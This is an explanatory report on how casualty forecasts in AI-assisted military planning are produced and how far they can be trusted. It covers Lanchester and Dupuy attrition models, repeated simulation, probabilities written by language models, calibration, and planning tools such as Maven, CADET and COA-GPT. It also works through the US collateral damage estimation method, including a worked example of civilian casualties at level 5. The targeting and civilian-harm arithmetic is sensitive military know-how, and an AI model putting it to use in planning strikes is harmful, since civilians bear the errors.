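# Casualty estimates attached to AI-generated military plans, and how far their probabilities can be trusted

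## What is a casualty estimate attached to an AI-generated plan?

A casualty estimate is a forecast of the losses a military operation will cause. In military usage, a casualty is a person killed, wounded, captured or missing. The estimate may cover a force's own troops, the enemy or civilians, and may be given as a number, a percentage, a colour on a chart or a phrase such as "low chance of casualties". A word, colour or category that stands for a range of probabilities is called a probability label.

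Armed forces now buy AI decision-support systems to help write their plans. These systems use AI to gather information, draft options or predict outcomes for a human who makes the decision. Many newer ones include a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next. A program that can write a plan can also write the casualty forecast attached to it. Whether anyone should believe that forecast depends on how the program produced it, which can't be determined from the label alone.

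### How a staff plans, and where AI comes in

When a headquarters receives a mission, its staff officers study the task, the ground and the enemy, then draft several courses of action, each a complete plan for carrying out the mission. To take a bridge, for example, they might propose landing troops by helicopter at night or sending armour up the road at dawn. They wargame each option by playing it through move by move against what the enemy is likely to do. They use the wargame to estimate expected losses, then compare the options on those losses, speed, fuel, ammunition and the chance of success. The staff recommend one option, and the commander chooses.

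In an August 2024 request to industry, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative*, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, called joint planning "complex, time-consuming, and resource-intensive". A Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in March 2026 describes sessions of around 40 specialists, weeks of work and binders full of paper. When new intelligence places a target further away, the planners may need different aircraft, which changes the crews, flight plans and fuel, and each specialist has to revise part of the plan. The report describes this updating as slow and often subjective, so the human judgment that software would replace was not fully reliable either.

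Software can take over parts of all these steps. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes decision-support systems that can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. DIU asked for similar programs that summarise intelligence, draft plans and orders, wargame the options automatically and compare their "advantages, disadvantages, and risks". The Journal describes one contract under which the Pittsburgh company Strategy Robot is developing software that can run through potentially millions of scenarios, so that planners can pick the actions more likely to achieve their objectives. This forecasts whether a plan will succeed, but a successful plan can still cause heavy casualties.

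The best-documented gain from AI planning so far is speed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that algorithms in a US Air Force experiment wrote courses of action about 400 times faster than human staff, though not all of the plans would have worked.

### What is public about the systems in use

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, which the government owns and the data company Palantir develops. According to ExecutiveGov's September 2026 article *Cameron Stanley*, it combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps, and lets users identify targets, weigh response options and track outcomes in one place. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs American operations in one region or field) had Maven licences by early 2026. It also reports that 20 people in one Army corps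 used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003.

Use of Maven is still spreading. NATO bought it for its European military headquarters in 2025 and announced in June 2026 that it was fully operational, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. In October 2026 the US Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, also reports that defence officials claim they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. These reports cover Maven's reach and speed, but not whether any forecast came true.

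The reports cited here do not establish which language model answers a Maven user's questions in late 2026, or whether that user can ask it for a forecast of losses. Palantir says its software can run Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, according to NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which draws on reporting by Wired. Unnamed US officials told the Journal in March 2026 that Claude was proving useful in the fighting in Iran. Neither account specifies what Claude contributed to any plan there. By then Anthropic had refused the government unrestricted use of its models, the Pentagon had labelled its products a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump had ordered the government to stop using them. In August a federal judge permanently blocked the label, according to *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026).

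NDTV describes Palantir's own demonstrations of a chatbot drafting options. The software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery. When the analyst asks what unit it might be, the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion, based on its equipment. The analyst can send a drone for more pictures and then ask for courses of action. The chatbot offers several, including an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team, which the analyst can send to a commander for approval. Once the commander has picked one, the software plans routes for the troops and assigns jamming equipment against the enemy's communications. NDTV mentions no casualty figure. An airstrike and a ground team endanger different people, and very different numbers of them, so a commander choosing between the two would need a casualty estimate.

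Thunderforge is DIU's project for planning at the larger scale of a whole combatant command. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that DIU awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025, with the Indo-Pacific and European Commands as the first users. DIU's statement, quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025), refers to large language models, "AI-driven simulations, and interactive agent-based wargaming". The agents are programs that work through a task in several steps by themselves. According to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk, they simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". Gokmen's *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (2026) reports that the project was still under way in May 2026. A sponsored page from that autumn, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, advertises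 faster planning at the two commands.

None of these accounts shows Maven, the Palantir demonstrations or Thunderforge displaying a probability of casualties. The closest is a plan for Thunderforge described on the blog of its vendor, Scale AI. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) write that Thunderforge's agents "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight, so that a commander's decision has "probability-weighted analysis" behind it. They do not specify which outcomes would be given probabilities. The chief executive of Smack Technologies said in Military Times' *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count* (2026) that the company's rival planning program, Omega, gives commanders options with the pros and cons of each. These could include expected losses, but he did not mention any.

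There is better evidence that people want such forecasts. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed what officials and companies had proposed for military AI and found "forecasting combat outcomes or COA success probabilities" among the uses (COA is short for course of action). In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven was expanding into modelling and simulation, the kind of software that could compute losses. Some classified system probably already shows a casualty figure beside each option, but this is a guess. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who have studied Maven at length, write that classification limits what they know about systems in use, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge extrapolating about the more secret ones.

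If a system does show a casualty figure, it could come from one of several sources. It may come from an attrition model, a set of equations or rules that computes losses from force sizes, weapons and conditions. It may be a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast, made before a strike, of harm to civilians and civilian objects. A commander may have to compare this estimate with a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. The figure may also be a stated probability, such as "5%", that a language model writes in its answer, whether or not it has calculated any losses. A stated probability is different from the probabilities the model computes for the next word.

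All of these can look the same on a screen. That matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The Journal's reporters illustrate this overreliance with the phrase "The computer said to do this," and many officials on military AI projects worry about it.

### What "low chance of casualties" leaves open

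A planning system might offer a commander a plan for 100 soldiers to seize a bridge before dawn and hold it for a week, and label it "low chance of casualties".

It is unclear whose casualties the label covers. It might include only the 100 soldiers, or also the helicopter crews who bring them, the enemy guards, and the families who live beside the bridge. An action that lowers the risk to one group can raise it for another. For example, shelling the far bank first may spare soldiers but kill residents. It is also unclear which harms count as casualties. If the system forecasts only deaths, its figure excludes a soldier who loses a leg.

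The chance of any casualties also depends on how many soldiers are at risk. Suppose each of the 100 soldiers has a 1% risk of becoming a casualty, and the risks are independent, so that one soldier's fate has no bearing on another's. The chance that all 100 come through unharmed is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one casualty. "Low" therefore describes each soldier's risk fairly, but not the chance that the commander will have a casualty to report. To bring the chance for the whole group down to 10%, each soldier's risk would have to fall to about 0.1%, or roughly one in 950.

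Independence is a strong assumption because soldiers travel together and come under fire together. The table keeps every soldier's risk at 1% and changes only how the risk is shared. It assumes that everyone aboard a lost vehicle or aircraft becomes a casualty.

| How the 100 soldiers share the risk | Average number of casualties | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
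| Each soldier separately | 1 | 63% | less than 1 in 10 million |
| Ten vehicles with ten soldiers each | 1 | about 10% | about 10% |
| One aircraft with all 100 aboard | 1 | 1% | 1% |

The three plans have the same average number of casualties, but their risks differ. The single-aircraft plan is by far the least likely to cause any casualties, but it is also the only one with a real chance of losing all 100 soldiers at once. A commander might reasonably prefer any of the three, but could not choose among them from the word "low" alone.

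The period the label covers matters as much. Seizing the bridge may take an hour and holding it a week, so a label that covers only the assault would leave out most of the danger. If the 1% is each soldier's risk per day, and the days are also independent, the chance of at least one casualty by the end of the week is 99.9%.

Finally, the estimate is a conditional forecast. It predicts what will happen if the force carries out a given plan, and it usually also assumes other things, such as the weather and the strength of the enemy. Suppose intelligence reports that only a handful of guards hold the bridge. If that is right, each soldier faces a 0.1% risk and the group has a 10% chance of at least one casualty. If a larger force is waiting there, each soldier's risk is 5% and a casualty is almost certain. A planner who is 90% sure of the intelligence should put the overall chance at about 19%.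 Both figures are correct, but the 10% assumes the intelligence is right while the 19% allows for it being wrong, and the same label could describe either.

Probasco and colleagues suggest that better wording can help. In their example, a system could give a 90% chance of an uprising, or it could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. They prefer the second wording because it shows the user what the number is based on. For the bridge, the estimate might read, "12 of 60 comparable seizures led to at least one casualty." This is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in comparable past cases, and a commander can ask how comparable the 60 are. But finding 60 such cases is difficult. Probasco and colleagues warn that military data are often scarce, partly because an adversary hides its most valuable capabilities.

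Even if the system gives a percentage instead of a label and specifies the people, the period and the assumptions, the percentage can be wrong. One of the two properties to check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 20% of the plans to which it assigns a 20% chance of casualties should end with casualties. One operation can hardly test this, since a 20% forecast is compatible with either result.

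Resolution is how well forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. If one operation in five ends with casualties, a system that gives every plan a 20% chance of casualties has perfect calibration but no resolution, so it cannot help a commander choose between going by helicopter and going by road.

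## How do planning systems predict a force's own and enemy losses?

Planning software can forecast losses by calculating them with an attrition model, simulating the battle many times and counting the outcomes, or having a language model write an estimate. Systems also combine these methods. For example, a simulation needs a rule for who gets hit, and an attrition model often supplies it.

### Attrition models

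Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published the best-known attrition equations during the First World War. His square law describes two forces that fire aimed shots at each other. Each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing. Let A and B be the numbers still fighting, let a be the rate at which one soldier on side A puts enemies out of action, and let b be the same rate for side B. Then:

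dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes both right-hand sides equal to −abAB. So aA² and bB² fall at the same rate, and aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 600 equally effective soldiers until the smaller side has nobody left. The difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers starts at 1,000² − 600² = 640,000 and stays constant. When the smaller side reaches zero, the larger side therefore has √640,000 = 800 soldiers left. It has lost 200, while the smaller side has lost all 600. Numbers matter so much because a larger force inflicts losses faster and can absorb more of them.

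The figure of 200 losses holds only if the two sides are equally effective. If each enemy soldier is one and a half times as effective, the sum becomes 1,000² − 1.5 × 600² = 460,000, and the larger side ends with about 678 soldiers, a loss of 322. If each enemy soldier is only half as effective, the larger side loses about 94.

Someone has to choose cut-offs to turn these results into labels. For example, a headquarters might call losses below 10% "low", from 10% to 30% "moderate" and above 30% "high".

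| Effectiveness of each enemy soldier | Losses among the 1,000 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 94 (9%) | Low |
| Equal | 200 (20%) | Moderate |
| One and a half times | 322 (32%) | High |

The forces are the same in every row. Near a cut-off, a small change in the assumption can change the label. At 1.4 times the effectiveness, the larger side loses 296 and the label is "moderate", while at 1.45 times it loses 309 and the label is "high". No staff could know an enemy's effectiveness that precisely before a battle. A more cautious headquarters might also set the cut-off for "high" at 15%, and 200 losses would then count as high even though the forecast was the same.

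Real forces rarely fight to the last soldier, so a planner also has to assume when the fighting stops. If the smaller side retreats after losing half its soldiers, the larger side loses 146 instead of 200. Lanchester wrote another equation, the linear law, for soldiers who fire into an area without seeing their targets. Under that law, equally effective forces lose soldiers one for one, so the larger side would lose 600 soldiers in destroying the smaller side's 600.

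Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, tried to derive such assumptions from the record of past battles. His Quantified Judgment Model calculates a force's combat power by multiplying its strength in troops and weapons by a set of factors for circumstances such as terrain and posture, and by a combat effectiveness value for the quality of its troops. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) lists leadership, training, morale, cohesion and fatigue among the things Dupuy wanted this last value to capture. He inferred it from how much better or worse a force had fought than its strength and circumstances would predict.

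Dupuy's method estimates casualties by multiplying a typical daily loss rate by factors for the situation. In an invented example, suppose comparable units lost 2% of their soldiers a day. A planner might multiply this by 1.5 because the force is attacking a prepared position, and by 0.8 because rough ground gives it cover. The result is 2.4%, or 24 casualties on the first day for a force of 1,000.

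Using a rate from past battles is a better starting point than guessing Lanchester's a and b, but Dupuy's model needs a separate test against real battles. The planner still has to assume that the enemy will fight as well next time as it did before. Gallitelli also cites South African mathematicians who found discrepancies in Dupuy's formula for combat effectiveness and seriously doubted that Lanchester's theories apply to real battles.

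### Attrition models inside planning software

The US Army's Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), begun in 1996, used a version of Dupuy's method. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how an officer enters a rough plan of 2 to 20 main tasks, which the program expands into as many as 500 detailed actions in about 20 seconds. The program adds 10 to 20 actions at a time and estimates losses and supplies as it goes, because a unit that has lost many of its vehicles may be too weak for its next task.

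CADET also makes assumptions about the enemy's response. When one unit passes through another's defensive line, for example, the program checks for enemy artillery in range, assumes that it will open fire, and plans return fire. The program stops there because, in its developers' experience, any further exchange is too uncertain to be worth planning. The loss estimate therefore depends on these assumptions as well as on the equations.

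CADET uses a modified version of Dupuy's equations. In *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, Ground, Kott and Budd (2016) report that the original equations gave results at odds with what users expected. The developers brought in panels of serving and retired officers and altered the equations and coefficients until the results matched the officers' experience. This may have corrected real faults, since Dupuy drew on older wars and the officers knew current weapons. But the model then reflected the officers' beliefs about battles rather than the record of past ones. If those beliefs were too optimistic, CADET's estimates would be too, and its users would probably not notice because the results would look right to them.

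A program written at the Swedish Defence Research Agency to plan for a mechanised battalion looks up losses in a table (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025, *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*). In the test scenario, an enemy force of 16 platoons advances along several roads on Rådmansö, on the Swedish coast. The program places up to 16 friendly platoons in 14 areas and works out what happens when the two sides meet.

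Each unit has a combat value, on a scale where 1.0 is a fully capable armoured battalion. When a fight begins, the program uses which side arrived first, and by how long, to determine who is attacking and how prepared the defender is. It then takes the ratio of the two sides' combat values and reads each side's percentage loss from tables that originate with the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth. It repeats this calculation until one side falls to 30% of its original combat value, and counts that side as eliminated. The program ignores terrain and weather.

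The same table applies to the battle of 1,000 soldiers against 600 if every soldier has the same combat value. Interpolating between the columns for equal forces and for two to one gives the larger side a loss of about 27%, or 267 soldiers, in the first round of a prepared attack on a prepared defence. If the larger side defends instead, it loses about 12%, or 117 soldiers. Lanchester's square law has no term for attacking or defending, so a planner would have to account for the difference by adjusting a and b.

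Some entries in the table are odd. In a prepared attack on a prepared defence, attackers with half the defenders' strength lose 20%, but attackers with equal strength lose 40%. It is hard to see why doubling an attacker's strength should double its percentage losses, and one of these figures may be a mistake. A program that searches for low losses could recommend a weaker attack because of it.

The program searches for a plan by scoring 256 ways of placing the platoons, then repeatedly making new placements from the best ones. With ten platoons, it examines about 4,500 placements in under eight minutes. Choosing the best of so many placements tends to favour plans whose losses the model understates.

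The program then groups similar plans and shows the ten best groups as coloured circles, from blue for a friendly win to dark red for a clear defeat. The colour comes from a score that gives the most weight to the enemy strength that breaks through and much less to friendly losses. Blue therefore does not necessarily mean few losses. If two plans both stop the enemy completely, but one leaves the friendly force with 90% of its combat value and the other with 40%, both are shown in blue, the second in a paler shade.

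Schubert and colleagues measured how good a score the search could find, how long it took, and how many platoons it needed to stop the enemy (seven). They did not compare the predicted losses with those of any real battle.

### Repeated simulation

A single run of an attrition model gives one loss figure, with no indication of how likely it is. To get a probability, the software draws a value from a range for each thing the planner is unsure of, simulates the battle, records the losses, and repeats this thousands of times. The percentage shown on the screen is the share of runs in which losses pass some threshold.

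A planning system can use the square law to simulate the battle. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy's 600 soldiers are as effective as the larger side's, a 25% chance that they are half as effective, and a 25% chance that they are 1.5 times as effective. Over many runs, the larger side loses 204 soldiers on average, and more than 250 in about 25% of runs. The system could report this as "204 casualties", "25% chance of heavy losses" or, with a suitable cut-off, "low risk of heavy losses".

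The 25% is the planner's guess about the enemy. If the planner had thought all three levels equally likely, the answer would have been 33%. Ten thousand runs would estimate either figure to within about one percentage point, but they would not help determine which guess was right. Simulation is more useful when many uncertainties interact, such as the weather, the arrival of reinforcements and the accuracy of weapons, because nobody can combine those in their head. Each still needs a realistic range.

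In COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army Research Laboratory, the repeated runs varied very little. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo draft plans and tested them in StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game whose units they adjusted to stand in for tanks, infantry and aircraft. In the test scenario, 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The language model gave each friendly unit one order at the start, and the game then simulated the battle.

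Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Some versions used a map image as well as text, and some revised their plans after one or two rounds of scripted human feedback. The researchers compared the results with those of earlier programs that had learned the scenario through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method. They also had a human expert play the scenario 15 times.

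The score rose by ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by ten for each retreat across a bridge and each friendly unit lost. The text-only COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the earlier programs, even without human feedback. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of the human expert's score. But COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the earlier programs while destroying about as many enemy units, and a commander who saw only the total score would have missed these extra losses. The expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most.

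Goecks and Waytowich suggest that losses were higher because COA-GPT's units followed their opening orders throughout, while the expert and the other programs could react during the battle. If so, the losses partly reflect how the test worked. In a real battle, both sides would react, but most of the enemy units in the game held fixed positions.

StarCraft II is also mostly deterministic, so a given plan plays out much the same way each time. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the spread in their results to differences between the plans. The runs are therefore useful for comparing plans, but of little use for estimating how much one plan's losses could vary with luck or the enemy's choices. The losses are counted in whole simulated units, with no specified number of people in each, and the researchers did not compare them with losses in any real operation. Thunderforge's planned overnight simulations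 will need to vary much more than these runs for their probabilities to be meaningful.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, an AI wargame that would play each friendly plan against the enemy's likely ones. Two of the three researchers work for South Korea's defence ministry and its weapons research agency. The wargame would give commanders a probability of success, an estimated damage rate and a reliability rating for each plan, and explain where the plan's advantages and weaknesses arose. The explanations could help a staff find a bad assumption. Park and colleagues have not built the system or measured anything with it, and they leave its validation to future work.

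### Estimates that a language model writes

A language model can also write a casualty estimate without using a model of combat. The user describes the mission, the forces and the terrain and asks how risky the plan is. The language model picks likely next words, so it may write "low risk of casualties" because similar phrases followed similar plans in its training text. If the user asks for a percentage, it generates the digits the same way. If it has already written "low", the percentage is likely to be small, because small figures usually follow that word.

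Newer language models can also work through a problem in steps or write and run a program. One of them could put 1,000 and 600 into the square law and calculate 200 losses. The accuracy of that answer would depend on whether the square law suits the battle and whether the two sides are equally effective. The model could also write "about 200" without calculating anything, so a user would need a record of the calculation to know which had happened.

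COA-GPT's instructions require the language model to explain in its overview of each plan why the plan is "acceptable", defined as balancing cost and risk against the advantage gained. The model writes this explanation before any simulation has run, so it has no simulated losses to weigh. Because every plan must include the claim, it doesn't help distinguish plans with heavy losses from those with light ones.

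COA-GPT simulates a plan once the commander has approved it, but in a system with no simulator, the commander would have only the language model's text. Knowing how language models work is not enough to determine whether the percentages they write match how often the predicted events happen, so this has to be tested in experiments.

### What trials of planning software have tested

Kott and colleagues tested CADET on five brigade-sized attacks from US Army exercises, for which they had the original staffs' handwritten plans. CADET produced its own plan for each attack, and a retired officer edited these plans, changing no more than 2% or 3% of the entries. The researchers then made a disguised copy of every plan. They made the human plans look computer-generated and the computer plans look human, adding spelling mistakes to the latter. This gave them 20 packages to grade.

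Nine judges, mostly serving Army and Marine officers, each graded four packages without knowing who or what had produced them. They gave marks out of ten for correctness and feasibility and for completeness, with 5 meaning typical of the plans they usually saw. CADET's average grade was 4.2 and the human staffs' was 4.4. Individual grades had a standard deviation of about 2, so a difference of 0.2 means little. CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours each, compared with an estimated 16 for the human staffs' plans.

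This is good evidence that CADET saved time without an obvious drop in quality, although a trial this small could have missed a moderate one. The trial does not show whether CADET's loss estimates were accurate. The judges did not grade those separately, and a plan can be correct, feasible and complete while its casualty estimate is wrong by half. Since nobody fought the battles, there were also no real losses to compare the estimates with.

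The US Air Force's recent trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), have a similar limit. In the second trial, in August 2025, AI tools and human staff planned strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense reported that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which made the tools about 400 times as fast per plan. According to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, researchers also collected data on the operators' performance, workload and teamwork with the machines.

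The third trial, in September 2025, assessed the quality of plans more closely. American, Canadian and British operators tried tools from seven teams, six of them from industry, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

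The gap is large, but the comparison favours the machines. The 97% is the best tool's result, while the 48% appears to cover the human planners as a whole. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not typically cover the scenario. The simulation also couldn't fully represent the weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays themselves.

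Before the third trial, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team running the experiments, said he hoped the machines would help show risk and "material gain/loss", according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Afterwards he said the tools had taken risk into account. But the published results concern speed and validity, and Henley mentions no casualty forecasts.

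### Whether to put numbers on war at all

Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, has a more basic objection. He draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, to argue that calculations leave out much of what decides a battle, such as courage and the will to fight, which are hard to quantify. Because the enemy reacts, nobody can be certain of an action's effects in advance. The information used in a calculation is often wrong, and a model built on past battles can't predict an enemy who does something new.

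Gallitelli's main example is the body count in Vietnam. Under Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, the Pentagon measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated enemy losses and played down their own to please their superiors, and the count did not measure the enemy's determination to go on. Gallitelli cites a later study by General Douglas Kinnard in which only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

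Developers fit attrition models to reported losses, so if units falsify their body counts, the model will reproduce the false figures. Forecasts of enemy losses would be especially vulnerable to this, because a force usually knows its own dead better than the enemy's. But body counts record past losses, so their failure does not show that forecasts must also fail.

Gallitelli wants commanders to use AI as a tool and keep their own judgement, and he acknowledges the case for metrics. The historian Christopher Lawrence used a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 to argue that force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates help in working out how battles turn out. Even Clausewitz called superior numbers the most common element in victory. Lawrence and Dupuy also allowed for morale, training and surprise, so the complaint that calculations ignore these factors applies more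 to a force ratio used alone than to their work.

Without the calculation, a commander choosing between two plans would still have to estimate the losses from each, and an officer doing this unaided would find the enemy just as unpredictable. Kott and colleagues note that human planners often disagree about attrition. With an explicit model, they can at least see which assumption they disagree about and change it.

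A model can also rank plans correctly when its absolute figures are wrong. Suppose one plan sends the 1,000 soldiers against all 600 enemies, while another bypasses 100 of them and fights only 500. If both sides are equally effective, the square law predicts losses of 200 soldiers under the first plan and 134 under the second. If the enemy turns out to be one and a half times as effective, the losses are 322 and 209. Both forecasts were far too low, but the second plan still loses fewer soldiers.

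The ranking holds only because the same error affects both plans. If the 500 are elite troops, one and a half times as effective, and the 600 are ordinary ones, the attacker loses 209 soldiers under the second plan and 200 under the first, so a commander who trusted the ranking has chosen the plan with higher losses.

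## How are expected civilian deaths from a strike calculated?

To forecast civilian harm from a strike, an analyst takes one target and one weapon, works out how far the weapon's effects reach, and estimates how many civilians will be within that distance. The arithmetic is simple and doesn't require a model of a battle, but the accuracy of the forecast depends on knowing who is in each building when the weapon lands.

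The most detailed public account of the American method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that applies across the US armed forces. A later edition is classified, according to Defense Daily, so outsiders can't check which details have changed.

An analyst can do the whole calculation by hand, using measurements, lookup tables and multiplication, but software makes it faster. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), authorised two programs, the Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System and the Fast Assessment Strike Tool-Collateral Damage. Defense Daily reported that by 2021 the Pentagon had a more automated tool, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. The calculation does not require machine learning. An AI planning program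 could run it and show the result beside a plan, but the result would have the same gaps as one worked out by hand.

### Five levels of "low" and "high"

The analyst first confirms that someone has identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. The analyst then measures outward from the target's edge or the aimpoint by a distance called the collateral effects radius. The area inside is the collateral hazard area, where the risk to civilians and their property is too high to accept without further analysis.

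If that area contains no civilian buildings or other protected objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If it contains any, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which assumes a more specific weapon or a more careful way of using it, usually shrinking the radius.

| Level | What the analyst assumes | What "low" means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Nothing protected inside the radius |
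| 2 | A precision-guided weapon | Nothing protected inside a radius for that class |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse | Nothing protected inside a radius for that warhead and fuse |
| 4 | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | Nearby buildings are outside a radius based on blast damage |
| 5 | The weapon and restrictions chosen earlier | Estimated casualties do not exceed the cut-off value |

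The radius allows for inaccuracy as well as for the warhead's effects. The errors include how far the weapon may land from its aimpoint and how far the target may be from its recorded position. The method measures each error as the distance that covers 90% of cases, then combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the errors are 6 and 8 metres, the total is √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres. This is less than their sum of 14 metres because both errors are rarely large in the same direction at once.

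At the first three levels, the radius is the distance beyond which a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound, meaning one that needs treatment at a medical facility. This threshold applies to one person, and the risk to a group is higher, as with the soldiers at the bridge. If ten people stood just outside the radius, each with an independent 9% risk, the chance of at least one serious wound would be 61%, and the estimate could still be "low". The true risk will often be smaller because the tables round the radii up.

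Level 4 uses a different threshold, based on damage to buildings. The manual defines it in one place as less than 1% structural damage and in another as less than a 1% probability of structural damage. A 1% chance that a house will collapse is very different from a few cracks that are certain to appear in its wall, so an analyst would need the underlying tables to know which definition the radius represents.

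A "low" estimate also means more risk at higher levels. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a "low" at level 1 as the lowest probability of collateral damage, and a "low" at level 4 with a precision-guided weapon as slightly elevated risk. They warn commanders that attacking any target analysed at level 5 carries significant risk, even if the estimate is "low".

The restrictions that protect civilians can also endanger the attacking force. For example, most fragments fly forward along a bomb's path, so an analyst may recommend a direction of attack that sends them away from houses, but that direction may take the aircraft over enemy air defences. For this reason, the manual treats the risks to the mission, to friendly forces and to civilians as linked.

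### Counting people at level 5

If the first four levels don't produce a "low", the analyst estimates a number of casualties. Some targets need this estimate anyway, including dual-use targets, which serve both military and civilian purposes. For each affected building or outdoor area:

Casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors, multiplied by the fraction of the building inside the radius. The population density, in people per 1,000 square feet, comes from a table for the region. The table has rows for different kinds of homes, schools, hospitals, shops and other places, and columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The public manual leaves these figures blank because each regional command fills in its own.

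The casualty factor is the fraction of people present who are likely to become casualties, and it can only be 1.0 or 0.25. It is 1.0 for people outdoors and people in dual-use targets. For most other buildings, it is 1.0 if any part of the building is within the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half.

In an invented example, a bomb aimed at a weapons store would affect an apartment block and a school. The block has three floors of 60 by 50 feet, or 9,000 square feet in all. Half of that area is inside the radius, but none is in the inner half. The school has one floor of 100 by 60 feet. A quarter of it is inside the radius, and part of that quarter is in the inner half.

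| Building | Affected square feet | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Casualty factor | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 4,500 | 2 / 6 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 6.75 |
| School | 1,500 | 20 / 0 | 1.0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | 33 | 7 |

Suppose the cut-off value is ten. The estimate exceeds it by day but not at night, so the result is "CDE 5 Low" with the restriction "Night attack only". (CDE stands for collateral damage estimation.)

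The night figure assumes that the school is empty after dark. If displaced families are sleeping there as densely as pupils sit in it by day, the total is 37. Commanders who know about the families can account for them, because the method allows current intelligence to replace the table's figures. The casualty factor can also change the result abruptly. If a slightly larger radius brought one corner of the apartment block into the inner half, the block's night estimate would jump from 6.75 to 27, although the people in it would be hardly closer to the explosion.

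The Joint Chiefs of Staff count the injured as well as the dead, and the formula doesn't separate them, so the 7 in this example is a forecast of deaths and injuries combined.

The 7 is neither a probability nor a simple average. Basing the densities on the standard maximum for each activity raises the estimate, while leaving out several causes of casualties lowers it. The formula doesn't show which effect is larger. The manual describes the method as conservative, but also instructs analysts never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count".

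### How the cut-off value came and went

In the 2015 manual, an estimate above the non-combatant casualty cut-off value makes the target "CDE 5 High". The strike then needs approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that authority. The cut-off is part of the rules of engagement for each operation, so the same strike can be "low" in one operation and "high" in another. With a cut-off of zero, even an estimate of 0.1 is "high", because the method rounds it up to one.

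In an interview with Defense Daily, Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traced these limits to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into a car. A military lawyer objected that the four people around him were civilians. Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, believed they were bodyguards but couldn't prove it, and Omar drove away. Several months later, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, held a conference to agree on numerical limits in advance. With a limit of six, for example, a commander could have attacked even if all four people were civilians.

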